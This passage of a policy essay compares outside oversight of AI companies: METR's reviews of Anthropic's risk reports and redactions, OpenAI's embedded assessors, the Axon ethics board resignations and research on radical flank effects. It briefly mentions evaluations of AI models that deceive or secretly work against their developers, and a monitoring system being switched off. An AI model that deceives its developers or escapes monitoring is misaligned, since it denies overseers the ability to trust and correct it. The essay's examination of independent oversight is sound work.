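In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report arguing that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. The argument relied partly on a survey of how people at the company used the models. METR thought the survey was too small and crude to show much, and found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a no. It accepted Anthropic's conclusion because of other evidence, but said the report did not adequately support it. METR then published two reviews, one of the report it had received and one of the revision it expected from Anthropic, and recommended the original review. This let readers compare the criticism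 with the changes that followed.

Anthropic still had a veto over a shorter review that METR published on 20 October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclosed the veto at the top of their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, and said that the company had redacted nothing and that they had changed none of their conclusions. That is reassuring about their review, but under such terms a company could block a harsher one and the public might never learn of it.

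Five days earlier, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) had announced that a team from METR was getting "employee-like access" and said that evaluators should not own shares in the company they evaluate. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff equivalent to about two and a half full-time people worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks from 12 August. They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work.

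On 5 November METR published its conclusion that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by a factor near 1.3 or 3. METR guessed that AI accounted for most of the acceleration.

METR also criticised the risk report that Anthropic published in August, having read both the public version and a private one. Brinsa (2026) compared the two versions in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. Anthropic said publicly that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below 2, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, though the true figure could plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly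 two" would have been more informative than "less than two". In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

No outsider, even an AI expert, could have noticed the difference between the two versions. AHM's members didn't need inside access in October, because everything they objected to was public.

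According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". This reason is believable, since rivals would want to know how to double their speed. But Anthropic could give the same reason for hiding something merely embarrassing, and readers would have no way of telling. METR did what it could about this by publishing a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers still have to trust METR about much of the evidence, but they can see from the table which parts.

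### OpenAI's embedded assessors

In September Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" to the company's internal systems. The programme OpenAI announced on 16 November is more limited. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four organisations: METR; Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models secretly work against their developers; Goodfire, which analyses what happens inside the models; and Transluce, a non-profit laboratory that investigates how models behave.

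Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out unusually detailed terms. Transluce's staff get six weeks from early December to examine how well OpenAI tests its models for faults such as deception. Transluce takes no payment, but OpenAI covers the computing costs and must approve each team member. Transluce can ask for more access at any time, and it will report publicly what it requested and what OpenAI declined.

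Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, though it can give those results to the Safety and Security Committee, part of the board of the foundation behind OpenAI. OpenAI therefore still controls what the public learns about these models, which are the kind AGMAI had complained about. Transluce can also take disputes over access or redactions to OpenAI's executives and the committee. Its complaints are more likely to succeed this way than through a letter to the company's press office, although the committee is part of the organisation under assessment.

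Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a longer project, in which six people will spend four months at OpenAI. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) reports that OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but cannot ask for a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable.

Another rule limits what Apollo can publish from conversations with OpenAI staff. If an engineer mentions that a monitoring system was switched off for a week, Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, for instance from the system's records. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how that limits the conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from gossip, but it makes an employee's warning much less useful when no record exists.

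Goodfire's role is closer to consultancy. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though it will publish some of them. Mowshowitz thought the arrangement looked like contract work. He also cited a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had turned it down. An organisation has a reason to please a company that might buy it, although Goodfire's refusal suggests it values its independence. OpenAI's rules include conflict-of-interest disclosures and "cool off periods", which usually make people wait before they move from assessing a company to working for it.

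Critics focused on how much access assessors had to OpenAI. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told MPR News (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for such assessments and that it expects to deepen the relationships. It also said that assessors can ask to speak to employees it has not already approved.

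The table compares the arrangements.

| What an adviser needs | AGMAI | METR at Anthropic | OpenAI's embedded assessors |
|---|---|---|---|
| No payment | Unpaid | Unpaid, with free use of Anthropic's models | Transluce is unpaid, and OpenAI covers its computing |
| Freedom to publish | Free, apart from confidentiality | Anthropic could redact any non-public information | OpenAI can ask for redactions; Transluce cannot publish results on internal-only models |
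| Access to evidence | No stated right to internal data | Internal data and about fifteen interviews | Selected models and records, with more if OpenAI agrees |
| Public record of advice and replies | Publishes its advice, but has no formal way to obtain or record replies | Published its criticisms and described what Anthropic removed | Transluce will list refused requests; Apollo can report refused confirmations |
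| A way to settle disputes | None stated | Could disclose disagreements over redactions in general terms | Transluce can go to executives and a board committee |
| Rules on conflicts of interest | No payment from companies | Anthropic says evaluators should hold no shares in it | Disclosures and cooling-off periods |
| Grounds for leaving | None stated | Can decline the next assessment | Can decline to continue after the pilot |

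AGMAI is the freest to speak but has the least evidence. That suits its first task, because mathematicians can judge a released paper without seeing anything secret. To tell the public how many problems OpenAI's model failed to solve, it would need access like METR's and would probably have to accept redactions in return.

METR and OpenAI's other assessors work on projects that end, so they can decline another without a dramatic resignation. AGMAI's members lack this advantage, but they could get it by committing to six months at a time and explaining, at the end of each term, why they had decided to continue or stop.

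None of these advisers can stop a company from acting. Apollo Research warned in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that such work "may not amount to much" if its findings carry little weight in decisions. An earlier group of advisers learned this when the company they advised went ahead without them.

### The Axon ethics board

Axon makes body cameras and Tasers, the stun guns that American police carry. From 2018 it had an ethics board of outside experts, including academics, lawyers, activists and former police officers. The board could only advise, but for several years the company often listened.

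The board's best-known success was persuading Axon not to put face recognition in its body cameras. In Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022), board members also said their influence led the company to withdraw a tool for collecting data from social media and to support laws on number-plate readers. They valued being able to tell the public and lawmakers what the company was thinking of building, which outsiders would otherwise have learned much later.

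In the spring of 2022, after more than a year of discussion, the board considered a small trial of drones armed with Tasers. Police would have used them only where an officer might otherwise have fired a gun. The board voted 8–4 against the trial but specified the controls it would want if Axon went ahead.

On 24 May, a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas. On 2 June, Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, announced that the company was developing Taser drones to station in schools and other public places, where surveillance cameras would watch for attackers. The board had never considered this use. Its chair, Barry Friedman, told The Markup that he had begged Smith not to announce the plan without consulting the board, which its operating principles required (*Axon’s Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones*, 2023).

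Nine members resigned on 6 June. Since only eight had voted against the trial, at least one of the nine must have supported it. They wrote that they had lost faith in Axon's "ability to be a responsible partner". They had accepted earlier rejections of their advice, but they left this time because the company had bypassed them on a far more dangerous plan, which included the constant surveillance they had warned against for years.

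Axon halted the project as the resignations became public. The resignations may have contributed, but they were probably not the only cause, since Smith also faced widespread criticism that week. Axon also gave up little by halting. Friedman said in Fronteras Desk's *Axon halts plans for Taser drone as 9 on ethics board resign* that, by the company's own best estimate, it was still a couple of years from having a product. Smith complained that the members had withdrawn before Axon could address their technical questions.

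In September 2022 Axon announced a new advisory council, which is led by an Axon executive vice-president and advises on a limited number of products each year. By the time The Markup investigated a year later, the old board's reports had disappeared from Axon's website. The company also returned to the idea of armed drones. In April 2023 it said it still saw opportunities for robots with "less-lethal" weapons, and in July it bought Sky-Hero, a Belgian maker of drones for soldiers and police. It had not yet sold an armed drone, and told The Markup it was still exploring the concept.

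After resigning, the former members published a report on Taser drones in January 2023. It recommended that any use of the drones require approval from local lawmakers and that a human always make the decision to fire. But the former members could no longer threaten to resign, they no longer knew what Axon was planning, and the company no longer had to hear their objections before it acted.

The members probably weren't wrong to resign. If they had stayed after Smith broke the rule requiring him to consult them, he would have had little reason to keep any other promise to them. But a company can replace its advisers and delete whatever they leave on its website. AGMAI has avoided the risk of deletion by publishing its recommendations on its own site.

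Ryan Calo, one of the nine, told The Markup that ethics was good, "but law needs to be a backstop".

### Whether refusers help advisers

A company may also listen more to its advisers when other critics refuse to deal with it. Sociologists call this a radical flank effect, in which a more extreme group changes support for a moderate one. The effect is positive when the moderates gain because they look reasonable by comparison, and negative when people come to dislike the whole movement, including the moderates.

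Waging Nonviolence (2022) traces the term to the sociologist Herbert Haines, who studied donations to seven American civil rights organisations between 1952 and 1970. He found that moderate organisations received more money as radical ones became more prominent. But donors may have been reacting to other events of those years, so the pattern does not prove that the radicals caused the increase.

Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg tested the idea in *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (2022). In two online experiments with 2,772 people in total, participants read about a moderate group in the animal rights or climate movement, and about another group that was either moderate or radical. The description of the first group was always the same, but participants supported that group more when the other one used radical tactics such as destroying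 property. The radical group made the moderates seem less extreme, so participants identified with the moderates more.

The researchers also separated a group's tactics from its aims. Radical tactics produced the effect, and radical aims alone did not.

Two years later, *Radical Climate Protests Linked to Increases in Public Support for Moderate Organizations* (Ostarek, Simpson and colleagues, 2024) looked for the effect outside an experiment. In November 2022 the British group Just Stop Oil spent a week disrupting the M25, the motorway around London. The researchers surveyed a nationally representative sample of 1,415 people before and after the protests. People who had become more aware of Just Stop Oil also came to identify more with Friends of the Earth, a moderate environmental group, and to support it more. Overall support for Friends of the Earth rose from about 50 to 53 per cent in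 two weeks. The rise is small, and other news may have contributed to it because the study could not randomly assign people to hear about the protests.

Other experiments had less consistent results. In *The Radical Flank*, Dasch, Bellm and colleagues had people read invented newspaper articles about protests. Among 485 readers of an article about university catering in Britain, a radical flank increased support for the moderates. Among 455 readers of one about an American campaign against fracking, it reduced support for the radicals instead. *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Popular Support for Social Movements* reports three experiments in which extreme tactics reduced support for the cause itself. But two newer studies, with 178 Australian students and 511 people in Britain, found that such tactics harmed the activists' reputation and not the wider movement's, according to Anthropocene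 Magazine's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025).

The experiments only weakly support treating AHM as the radical flank and AGMAI as the moderates. AHM's aims are stricter than AGMAI's, but its members sign a pledge and publish statements, which are much milder tactics than blocking a motorway. If Simpson and his colleagues are right that the effect depends on tactics rather than aims, AHM may do little to make AGMAI look moderate. People may not even see the groups as parts of one movement. An AHM member who thinks that advisers lend OpenAI their credibility may regard AGMAI as closer to the company than to her.

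Besides, all these studies measured what people thought of the groups. OpenAI's decision on whether to stop testing its models on open problems does not depend on which mathematicians it likes. Public sympathy for AGMAI would matter to the company only if it affected customers, employees or lawmakers.

Hirschman's account suggests that refusers could help more directly. If OpenAI dismissed AGMAI's members, or they resigned, the company would want to replace them with people whom other mathematicians respect. This becomes harder as more such people refuse to work with OpenAI, so the company stands to lose more if AGMAI leaves. AHM's members can therefore strengthen the advisers' position without speaking to them. But this helps AGMAI only if OpenAI believes the advisers might leave. Otherwise, the shortage of replacements only makes AGMAI more valuable as a source of good publicity.

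AHM can also make leaving less lonely for an adviser. An AGMAI member who resigned in protest would have a thousand colleagues ready to publicise her reasons, though some would probably also criticise her for having joined.

The medallists' letter led OpenAI to seek advisers, which is evidence for the value of protest. But it provides little evidence about the value of AHM's pledge, because the medallists did not ask anyone to refuse anything.

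### How a company can use a split

A company that faces two groups of critics can also choose the friendlier one, make it a minor concession, and announce that the profession is satisfied. The Pentagon did much the same when it turned from psychiatrists to psychologists. OpenAI had other experts available in October when AGMAI wanted the physics result released immediately. Axon set up a new council with one of its own executives in charge.

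When its critics disagree, OpenAI can more easily use one group to dismiss the other. If AGMAI recommends a way to release 700 papers and AHM says that nobody should have produced them, OpenAI can follow some of AGMAI's advice and dismiss AHM as unreasonable. But the groups broadly agree on testing advanced problems with internal models, and AHM quoted AGMAI's request in its own statement. OpenAI can still ignore both on that issue, as it has, but it cannot use either group's position as an excuse.

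The Association for Human Mathematics (AHM) went beyond this common ground in its October statement, which urged mathematicians to "discontinue their work with OpenAI". If AGMAI's members had left at once, they would have lost the chance to win changes by threatening to leave. It would have been better to tell OpenAI which demand it had to meet for them to stay. AHM could have supported that demand even while considering it too mild.

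The groups could also agree on minimum terms for any adviser, even though AHM's members would refuse to advise under any terms. AI evaluators have already begun to do this. Transluce will use AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, to document the conditions of its work at OpenAI, so readers can see where its terms fall short. A similar standard for mathematicians might require unpaid advisers, public recommendations and a list of any evidence the company withheld. If OpenAI then found friendlier mathematicians who accepted weaker terms, both groups could point to the missing terms without questioning anyone's motives.
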